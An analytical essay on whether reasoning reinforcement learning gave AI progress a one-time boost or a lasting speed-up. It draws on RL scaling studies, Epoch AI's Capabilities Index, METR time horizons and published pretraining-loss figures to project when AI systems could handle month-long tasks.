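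In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) found no clear ceiling on the gains from more RL compute, but the gains came very slowly. They trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 50,000 mathematics problems and measured the error rate on similar problems held out of training. A tenfold increase in RL compute cut the error rate by about 14 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model and by less than 2 percent for the smallest. At its measured rate, even the largest model would need about 27,000 times more RL compute to halve its errors.

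With the same RL budget, Tan's larger models always beat the smaller ones. But the comparison counts only RL compute, which weakens it as evidence about the best split. Alibaba had used far more compute to pretrain the larger models, and Tan's team suggests that this explains their advantage. The team also expects the pattern to weaken at larger sizes, since a model that starts with fewer errors has harder ones left to fix.

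More recent work shows how hard it is to tell a straight line from the early part of an S-curve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, and the two fits were often almost identical. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, scores in the run on mathematics alone stayed close to the straight line, but those in the run on mathematics and programming levelled off and fell further and further below it. Predictions were also less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

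At a much larger scale, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports log-linear improvement over thousands of RL steps. The model has about a trillion parameters, uses 35 billion of them for each token, and began RL without having seen any examples of reasoning. It reached 97 percent on the 2025 AIME competition, which leaves almost no room to improve on that test, so a developer can continue the log-linear trend only by moving to harder tasks.

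*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) examines RL without pretraining in two video-game environments. Using small runs, the researchers predicted the best model size and training settings for runs with ten times more compute, and their performance forecasts held for runs with up to a hundred times more. This worked only after they replaced the raw game score with an Elo rating, which ranks agents by how often they beat one another. In one of the games, the best model size at first shrank as compute grew. They therefore doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law. If some don't, there is no universal best split between pretraining and RL.

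A developer also has to divide the RL budget among the number of questions, the number of attempts at each question, and the size of the model. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) recommends sampling more questions when the budget allows few training steps and more attempts per question when it allows many. Tan and colleagues likewise found that the best number of attempts grows with the budget. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) also counts the compute used to judge answers, which can be considerable when another model does the judging. A developer who divides the RL budget badly gets a lower b and will underestimate the share of compute that RL should get.

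### Does RL work better at larger scale?

Forethought thinks that the gains from reasoning RL are probably scale-dependent, like the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. The main reason is that a model learns from RL only if it sometimes succeeds. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, compares several attempts at the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question if every attempt fails. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each question. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it can learn from only about one question in 600. If it succeeds once in ten, it can learn from about four in five. Better pretraining can therefore increase the number of useful questions by raising the model's success rate.

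The experiments above fit this account. In chess, the slope rose with pretraining. Tan's largest model improved about nine times faster than the smallest on a logarithmic scale, and Khatri's larger model needed far less RL. On the easiest chess puzzles, however, the best-pretrained models had some of the flattest slopes because they were already close to a perfect score. Scale seems to help RL only while the tasks are still hard for the model.

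Forethought knows of no study that gives the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning RL as a function of training compute, and it doubts that a clean experiment is possible. RL comes after many choices about data and pretraining that also affect the result. RL's most valuable effect is probably on unfamiliar tasks, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

If the gains depend on scale, progress from RL could continue after its share of the budget stops growing, because each larger pretraining run would make the next round of RL more productive. The compute-equivalent gain from RL would keep growing with compute, as Chinchilla's gain over the 2020 rule did, and would stall if compute stopped growing. Scale dependence is also a reason not to cut pretraining to free up compute for RL, since the cut would make RL less productive.

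### Would one stage crowd out the other?

If pretraining and RL have different returns, the shape of those returns determines whether a large enough budget should go almost entirely to one of them. With log-linear returns, different slopes give an uneven split, such as 75 to 25, but it stays the same at every budget. With power laws, the split changes as the budget grows.

Suppose each stage removes a separate source of error, so that the total error is

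$$\frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{Q^{\beta}}$$

Setting the returns per FLOP equal gives

$$Q \propto P^{\frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}}$$

If RL reduces its part of the error more slowly than pretraining does (β smaller than α), the best plan gives RL a growing share, because RL's part makes up more and more of the remaining error. With invented but plausible exponents of 0.15 for pretraining and 0.05 for RL, the ratio of RL to pretraining rises by only about 50% for every hundredfold increase in pretraining. RL's share therefore approaches 100% only at budgets that developers can't afford.

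The direction reverses if each stage instead adds its own capability, which grows as a power of its compute. The stage with faster returns then ends up with nearly all the compute. We can't yet tell from benchmark scores which assumption about how the stages combine is more accurate, so an argument for putting nearly all the compute into one stage doesn't establish which stage it should be.

The usual reply is that neither stage can replace the other. Pretraining supplies broad knowledge and the first few successes that RL needs to start learning. RL lets a model practise things that text rarely shows step by step, such as using tools to complete a long programming task. A developer who needs both would give each stage some minimum amount of compute, even if one stage had better returns on tasks that either could teach.

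It is less certain how much RL adds beyond what pretraining provides. In chess, RL on easy puzzles mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5 percent, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

For each of 240 questions, Cheng's team compared 16 answers from a model before RL with 16 after it. The model used fewer strategies per question after RL, 2.7 on average instead of 3.2, but about 13 percent of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 earlier answers to that question. The original model might have found those strategies too with more than 16 attempts. In a planning game where the original model rarely succeeded, RL raised the share of problems it could solve within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent, but on a mathematics competition the share fell.

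The gains are also narrow. Tan's models improved on mathematics they had not seen but barely on programming or science, and the largest got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng's model improved at programming after the team added programming problems to its training, but it did not improve at everything. If RL mostly teaches the skills developers train, they have to pay for training in each new skill separately.

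The best argument for a rising RL share is that a model may need RL on many different skills. The chess experiment could not have detected this effect because it used one game and one kind of reward. A developer that wants a model to do accounting, laboratory planning and software work might spend well over 25 percent of its compute on RL, even if 25 percent is best for any one benchmark. But if the share starts at 25 percent, RL compute can outgrow the total budget by a factor of four at most, because the share cannot exceed 100 percent.

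## Did progress slow once reasoning RL had been scaled up?

By the end of 2025, some developers were probably using about as much compute for reasoning RL as for pretraining, so RL compute could no longer grow tenfold every few months. If the fast progress since 2024 depended on that growth, progress should have slowed in 2026. Neither of the main public measures of capability shows a clear slowdown. But according to figures OpenAI published in November, its pretraining began to improve much faster in early 2026, which may have hidden the end of the boost from reasoning RL.

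### A one-time boost or a faster rate

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, argued soon after the first reasoning models appeared that their gains might remain a one-time improvement. Other developers had roughly matched o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, on benchmarks after post-training on only 15,000 to 120,000 problems. Nesov thought useful problems with checkable answers might run out, and that nobody had shown the method working at near the scale of pretraining. He still expected the gain to matter, because developers could apply the method to ever larger pretrained models.

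Ord agrees in part. He expected RL to become expensive to scale soon after GPT-5. He was also less hopeful about pretraining, which he thought had brought fewer practical benefits since GPT-4 than the industry had expected.

OpenAI took the opposite view when it introduced o3 in April 2025, writing that large-scale RL followed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as the pretraining of its GPT models. That would make RL a second way to scale. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, go further and think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

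These views led to different predictions for 2026. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cited Epoch AI's estimate that post-training compute could keep its growth rate for little more than a year. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he expected no pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. Such a run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs for three months. If he was right and the reasoning gains were one-time, 2026 would fall after cheap RL growth had ended and before the next generation of pretraining runs had finished. Anyone who expected a lasting change in the growth rate would have predicted another year like 2025.

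### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks into one score. No model has taken every test, so Epoch AI uses a statistical model to estimate the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. A good score on a benchmark that strong models find hard counts for more. For a related index of mathematics, Epoch AI gives the chance that model i answers question j correctly as

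$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. With a equal to 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73 percent chance. Epoch AI then rescales ability so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

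The formula for the *Epoch Capabilities Index* sets the size of a point, so steady growth on the index need not mean steady growth in any particular skill. According to Epoch AI, a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and developers can optimise for the benchmarks.

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. It warned that the scores for early models are very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also dated the acceleration to April 2024, though its method is prone to false positives.

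Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted the next six months. They did this for the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons (described below), the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For every measure except WeirdML, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep.

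That pattern combines a one-time gain with a faster rate, but the comparison probably exaggerates the change in rate. Epoch AI's series of leading non-reasoning models ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved over most of that period, so the baseline was unusually slow.

The index shows no sign of slowing in 2026. Epoch AI describes the growth since September 2024 as linear, at 14 points a year. The best of its published scores rose from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025, or 14.8 points a year, and then to 162.5 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 14.9 points a year. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by autumn.

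### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can handle. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, so a model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

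*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Those two figures alone imply a doubling every 4.2 months. At the older rate of one doubling about every seven months, an hour would have grown to only about 7 hours.

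Epoch AI dated the change in METR's series to October 2024 and put the acceleration at 40 percent. That is six months later and much smaller than the change in the Capabilities Index, but it roughly coincides with the first reasoning models.

Forecasters who knew about the acceleration still underestimated it. At the start of 2026, the best measured horizon was about 5 hours. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, calculated that the old trend would raise it to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. As she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released that model in February, two and a half months after the previous leader.

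The table compares the 2026 results with those expected under each view. The index's old rate is 6 to 8 points a year, and its faster rate is 14 to 15. For METR's horizons, the old doubling time is 7 months and the faster one is 3.6 months.

| Measure | Starting point | At the old rate | At the faster rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Index, June 2026 | 155 in December 2025 | 158–159 | 162 | 162 |
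| METR time horizon, November 2026 | about 5 hours in November 2025 | about 16 hours | about 50 hours | up to 27 hours, on harder tasks |

The index result fits the faster rate better than the old one, but Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5, 159 to 166, almost includes the score predicted from the old rate.

The METR result falls between the two. Growth from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 27 hours by November looks even slower, about one doubling every eight months, but METR changed its tasks in between. The 12-hour estimate comes from a set that METR (2026) had just enlarged from 170 to 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or longer. A model can have a different horizon on a different set of tasks, so the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment's team estimated deserves more weight than comparisons of single models across sets. The comparison does show how much the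 apparent pace depends on the few tasks long enough to challenge the best models.

### The flat years in pretraining

The index and the time horizons measure finished models, so they cannot show how much of a gain came from pretraining. Pretraining loss can, because developers measure it before any reasoning RL. Leading laboratories rarely published it before November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's figures back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that developers adopt common limits on this loss to control the pace of progress.

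Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token of a test text, one looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

OpenAI measured loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.91), or about 40 percent, for the correct token. The typical probability therefore rose from 37 percent to 40 and then to 47.

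Most of the improvement in pretraining loss after GPT-4 came in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

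Anthropic published its own curve two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling study, argues in the post that loss is a good research tool but leaves out what models gain from RL. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists examples from the post, with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index.

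| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher (about 18 on Epoch AI's own index). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap to RL. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than either model but still scored 12 points below o3. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

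This is the best evidence that better pretraining did not cause the 2024 acceleration. It does not separate the effect of RL training from that of longer thinking, because o3's score depends on both.

### A faster fall in loss, but the same slope on the index

The index did not start rising faster when the loss started falling faster. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the index score rose by 10 points. Between February and autumn 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.1 on METR's fitted line. At the earlier ratio, that would correspond to a gain of more than 30 points, but the best score rose by only about 10.

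There are several possible reasons. GPT-4.5 is a single example, and the same fall in loss may add fewer points at higher levels of the index. Or gains from pretraining may have replaced fading gains from reasoning RL, in which case the index's steady slope would hide the slowdown that the one-time view predicted. This is the strongest argument for that view in the 2026 evidence, although it depends on a rough conversion from loss to index points.

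According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR offered another explanation in a research note on 5 December. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain why the loss departs from its trend while the Capabilities Index and METR's own index do not. METR says that such notes get less review than its usual reports.

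The shape of the loss curve might also be partly a measurement error, as Ord suspects. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that the held-out text is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The change matters because loss is an average per token. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 3 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.94 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement of about 0.03, more than the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. Such an error could make progress after GPT-4 look slower than it was, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

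Loss can mislead in other ways too. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite loss but could still be extremely capable.

### One speed-up, arriving twice?

The index tracks the best model from any company, so its slope can change because a different company takes the lead. In November 2026, nostalgebraist examined the companies separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI led the field then, so the frontier's acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in 2024 but began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, which allowed Anthropic to catch up.

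Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research. Nobody proposed this for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because agents were still poor. nostalgebraist asks why large-scale reasoning RL could not have caused both, reaching Anthropic about a year later. If each company sped up once, the two accelerations are not evidence that progress keeps accelerating.

Epoch AI's scores broadly support the per-company pattern. OpenAI's best score rose by about 14 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Anthropic's rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and then by about 22 a year up to Claude Fable 5. The last figure depends heavily on Fable 5, since it falls to 16 if the calculation stops at Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier.

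The same scores also count against the single-cause explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could think at length before answering. It scored 7.5 points more than the Sonnet released four months earlier, with nearly the same pretraining loss. Over the next seven months, Anthropic's best score rose at a rate of only about 9 points a year. So Anthropic had already gained from reasoning well before the acceleration that nostalgebraist attributes to reasoning RL. The explanation still works if the early gain took little RL compute and Anthropic scaled up RL only in late 2025, but Anthropic has not published its RL budgets.

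dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, offers a different reading, based on a graph of Anthropic's models that METR published. It attributes much of the change to Mythos, a new and larger family of models, which produced a jump. Scores then rose about 1.6 times as fast as before, which dprkay thinks may partly reflect Anthropic's use of Mythos in its own research. METR had argued that a jump alone could not explain its data.

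The graph comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic's acceleration came from larger models, more RL or help from AI.

### Larger runs or stored-up research?

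Pretraining could have kept progress fast in 2026 because developers used more compute or because they used it better. OpenAI's loss figures give dates but not compute, so we can't use them to tell these explanations apart. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would settle much of the question.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks both happened at OpenAI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining followed five or six months later, enough time for a larger run, since outsiders estimate that the biggest runs take three to four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied the accumulated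 research, and then used computing capacity it had built up in the meantime.

If gw is right, the recent fall in loss is itself a catch-up phase. The loss fell from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in late 2026, an average of about 0.04 a year, which is roughly a quarter of the recent rate. The fall should slow towards about that average once OpenAI has used up the stored improvements. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as early as 2027.

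Very large runs seem less important at Anthropic. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, so better methods and data must account for much of Anthropic's progress. The same article describes three unreleased Anthropic models, the latest from November, which had a much lower loss and a clearly higher index score than any model the company had released.

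### Data, environments and help from AI

More spending on data and practice environments could also have kept reasoning RL productive after its compute stopped growing so fast. If this mattered most, scores should have risen fastest on the kinds of task that developers bought data and environments for. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, without external tools. RL training has not focused on this kind of task, and Epoch AI found no acceleration on the benchmark, which offers some support. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change. More RL compute on the same kinds of task would also produce this pattern, so we cannot tell from benchmark scores whether compute or better environments mattered more.

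If better models speed up research, which leads to better models, growth should keep accelerating. The Capabilities Index rose at the same rate in both halves of the period from September 2024 to June 2026, which suggests that any such effect was small or that it offset a slowdown elsewhere. The faster fall in OpenAI's loss could be an early sign of AI-assisted research, but two years of accumulated human research would explain it equally well. dprkay also expects a fairly long delay between a model becoming available and its effect on later models, so results from mid-2026 would reflect the agents of 2025.

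### Longer thinking

Pachocki notes that step-by-step reasoning does not reduce a model's pretraining loss. A developer can therefore raise benchmark scores without changing the loss by getting models to think longer, as happened between GPT-4o and o3.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 benefited from more thinking only up to about the maximum used in training. If a model had trained with up to 100,000 tokens per task, a million would not help further. He believes that within the past year developers have begun to train models that keep improving beyond their training limit, perhaps only in some subjects. He calls this compute extrapolation.

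Tillman also defines a slope for it. Let f be the curve that relates performance to compute per task within the range used in training, and N the upper end of that range (he uses the 99th percentile, weighted by compute). At a larger amount X, performance is

$$f(N) + p\,\big(f(X) - f(N)\big)$$

where p is the slope. Suppose a model scores 50 at N and gains 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute below N. With ten times more compute than N, it would score 70 if p were 1, 60 if p were 0.5, and still only 50 if p were 0.

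If Tillman is right, developers have found a second gain from longer thinking. That would support a position between the two views, in which each technique yields a bounded gain but another arrives before progress slows. It would also help explain why METR's time horizons kept growing, because models can use more compute on long tasks. Testing models from 2025 and 2026 with the same token budgets would show how much of the recent progress depends on longer thinking, and would also test METR's hypothesis about output tokens.

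### Checkable tasks

All of Epoch AI's evidence for an acceleration comes from measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these subjects, where reasoning RL works best. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

Kinniment's team found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, and on the team's coding and optimisation tasks the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. But showing that progress on hard-to-score tasks has accelerated would require comparable results from before 2024.

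The choice of benchmarks therefore affects estimates of how large the 2024 acceleration was in AI work generally, more than judgments about whether it has ended in mathematics and programming. The index included many of the same kinds of test before and after 2024, so a bias towards checkable subjects would not by itself keep the trend line straight in 2026. However, developers can keep it straight for a while by training models on whatever the benchmarks test next. A slowdown in work such as management or writing, where no program can judge the result, might not show up in any of these measures.

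## How should a forecaster use these precedents?

The 2026 scores don't settle whether reasoning RL was a one-time gain, so a forecaster has to rely partly on the earlier cases. The table lists the answers to the four questions from the opening section for each case.

| | Chinchilla | GPUs | Instruction tuning | Reasoning RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underused input | Training text: about 1 token per parameter instead of 20 | Parallel arithmetic | Human instructions and preferences, almost unused | Compute on checkable tasks: about 1% of pretraining compute or less |
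| Size of the gain | About 2-fold in compute | 5- to 73-fold in speed, none in FLOP | Roughly 12-fold for all post-training; none to 3,900-fold by test | Roughly 10-fold for early models, half of it from longer thinking |
| What stopped it | Equal returns | Nothing left to switch | Each recipe saturated | Parity ends cheap growth; tasks may run short |
| Progress afterwards | No visible slowdown, on weak evidence | Training compute grew about three times as fast | Hidden by later post-training gains | No clear slowdown by November 2026 |

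The earlier gains were all bounded, but overall progress did not visibly slow after any of them. The closest thing to a slowdown came around mid-2020, when compute for the largest language models had caught up with the biggest training budgets and its growth fell to 5-fold a year. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that the gain from reasoning RL is bounded without knowing whether overall progress will slow.

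### Three cases, all successes

Three cases are too few to give a useful probability of a visible slowdown after a one-time gain. If the true chance were 40 percent, three gains in a row would show no slowdown 22 percent of the time. Even at 60 percent, this would happen 6 percent of the time.

The cases also overlap, since Chinchilla and instruction tuning both date from 2021 and 2022 and developers soon used them in the same models. Most of the progress that followed one also followed the other, so a forecaster should count it only once.

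People remember these precedents because they worked. To judge whether the next neglected input will produce a gain, a forecaster would also need to know about the failures, which researchers rarely publish. This matters less for reasoning RL, which has already produced gains. But whether people remember a gain may also depend on what followed it. The move to GPUs is famous partly because training compute kept growing for years, and a similar gain that led to no further progress would be easier to forget. If so, these precedents overrepresent gains that led to more progress.

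The transformer is missing from the list because it did not exist before 2017, so nobody had neglected it. Gundlach's team found that it was the largest single gain since 2012 and that its advantage grows with compute. Including it makes the group's gains look less bounded.

The precedents are also different kinds of change. Chinchilla corrected the ratio of model size to training data, GPUs were new hardware, and instruction tuning added a stage of training. An average of their gains would be meaningless, so asking which one reasoning RL resembles is more useful.

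### Which precedent fits reasoning RL?

The case for Chinchilla as a precedent is that pretraining and RL share one budget, RL started with a tiny share of it, and shifting more compute to RL stops helping once the returns are equal. The size of the gain also fits. The equal-returns formula gave a 1.8- to 3.2-fold gain from raising RL from 1 percent of compute to its best share, and training contributed about threefold to the early gain. However, those early models used only a fraction of the RL compute that later ones did, so they probably had not achieved the whole gain. Chinchilla also had no counterpart to longer thinking, which supplied the other half of the early gain.

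GPUs are the precedent for a bounded gain that makes further spending worthwhile. Reasoning models have earned money. The AI Futures Project (2026), a group that forecasts AI progress, reports in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, find that the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Capabilities Index, about a year of progress at the recent pace.

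That link can also work in reverse. If the index went back to 7 points a year, the same relation would give only about threefold revenue growth, and developers would have less money for the next round of compute. Compute also hasn't responded as it did after 2010. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with no obvious jump after the first reasoning models. AlexNet's researchers used two video cards and had far more room to increase spending than leading developers, who now spend tens of billions of dollars a year.

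Instruction tuning is the closest precedent for reasoning RL. Both are stages of post-training, both help most on tasks like those that developers train on, and both depend on feedback that is costly to produce. The scarce input was human judgment for instruction tuning and is hard tasks with reliable checks for reasoning RL. But reasoning RL has used far more compute, about as much as pretraining at some developers, while instruction tuning never used more than a few percent of that amount. The end of cheap compute growth should therefore matter more for reasoning RL.

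The comparison with instruction tuning suggests that gains from any fixed recipe will flatten, unevenly across skills, and that another source of feedback may follow, but it gives almost no information about when either will happen.

### From 27 hours to a month of work

The choice of precedent matters more for distant milestones than for near ones. Kinniment and colleagues measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings still needed is

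$$n = \log_2\frac{167}{27} \approx 2.6$$

The table converts this into dates, and does the same for a year of work (2,000 hours, or 6.2 doublings). In the middle row, horizons double every 3.6 months for one more year, then every 7 months, as they did before 2024.

| Growth from November 2026 | A month of work | A year of work |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3.6 months throughout | 9 months (September 2027) | 22 months (October 2028) |
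| Every 3.6 months for a year, then every 7 | 9 months (September 2027) | 32 months (July 2029) |
| Every 7 months from now on | 18 months (June 2028) | 43 months (July 2030) |

A slowdown that begins a year from now would delay the year-long milestone by ten months but wouldn't affect the month-long milestone, which models would already have passed. So two forecasters can disagree about whether the fast pace will last and still agree about 2027.

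Even if growth returned to the old rate immediately, a one-time gain would leave a lasting lead. Reaching 27 hours by November 2026, instead of the 7 hours implied by the old rate, would put progress about 13 months ahead of the old trend.

Errors in the starting point also move these dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier results, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in the 27-hour starting point would move the milestones by about 4 months at the fast rate and 8 months at the slow one.

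The same factor makes it hard to recognise a slowdown. By September 2027, the horizon would be 167 hours at the fast rate and about 69 at the slow rate, a ratio of 2.4. If METR changed its tasks again before then, the change could hide a difference of that size.

The meaning of a horizon is a larger uncertainty. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons predicted from benchmark scores with horizons measured on real work inside OpenAI and Google, both at 80 percent success. The predictions were 33 times longer than OpenAI's measurements and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the fast rate and almost three years at the slow one. Naam extrapolated the predicted horizons from the Capabilities Index, so part of the gap may come from that conversion. Still, for a forecaster who cares about practical work, the gap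 could matter more than whether reasoning RL was a one-time gain.

### What the published forecasts fit

In its original time-horizon paper (Kwa et al., 2025), METR found a doubling time of about seven months. In January 2026, after enlarging its set of tasks, it estimated 196.5 days for the whole series and 130.8 days for models released since 2023. At those rates, a 27-hour time horizon would grow to a month of work in 17 and 11 months, respectively.

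The enlarged task set barely changed the rate for the whole series, which had been 195.8 days, but it shortened the recent figure, which had been 165.3 days. The recent rate therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the models.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to be careful about the starting date. It estimates how the difficulty of 228 tasks for AI varies with the time people need to do them, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had left that range by March 2025, when they reached an hour. This could exaggerate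 growth in a series that starts earlier, but it can't explain the rapid growth since then.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that task horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. He extrapolated with an intermediate doubling time of 170 days, which put month-long tasks at 80 percent reliability four years away, in 2029. That is 8.6 doublings, which would take 3.2 years at the 2025 pace and 4.9 years at the historical pace. He had little confidence in the extrapolation because he expected compute growth to slow near the end of the four years and thought horizons might by then be growing faster than exponentially.

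The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes compute and research as explicit inputs. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a leading developer's coding work. The forecasters start from METR's series and estimate how much training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, the milestone would require. They then project compute, research staff and help from AI. Projected progress slows if compute or staff grows more slowly, and speeds up with help from AI.

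The forecasters also assume that each doubling of the time horizon takes less effort than the last. AI systems that outperform people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a plain exponential never reaches. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, found that this assumption moved his date for the Automated Coder by five years.

Epoch AI instead forecast when the growth of RL compute would slow and said that progress might slow with it, without giving a date for any capability. When it later tested for acceleration, it fitted separate lines to ordinary and reasoning models.

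| Forecast | Rate it fits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 170 days per doubling, a compromise | Month-long tasks at 80% reliability in 2029 |
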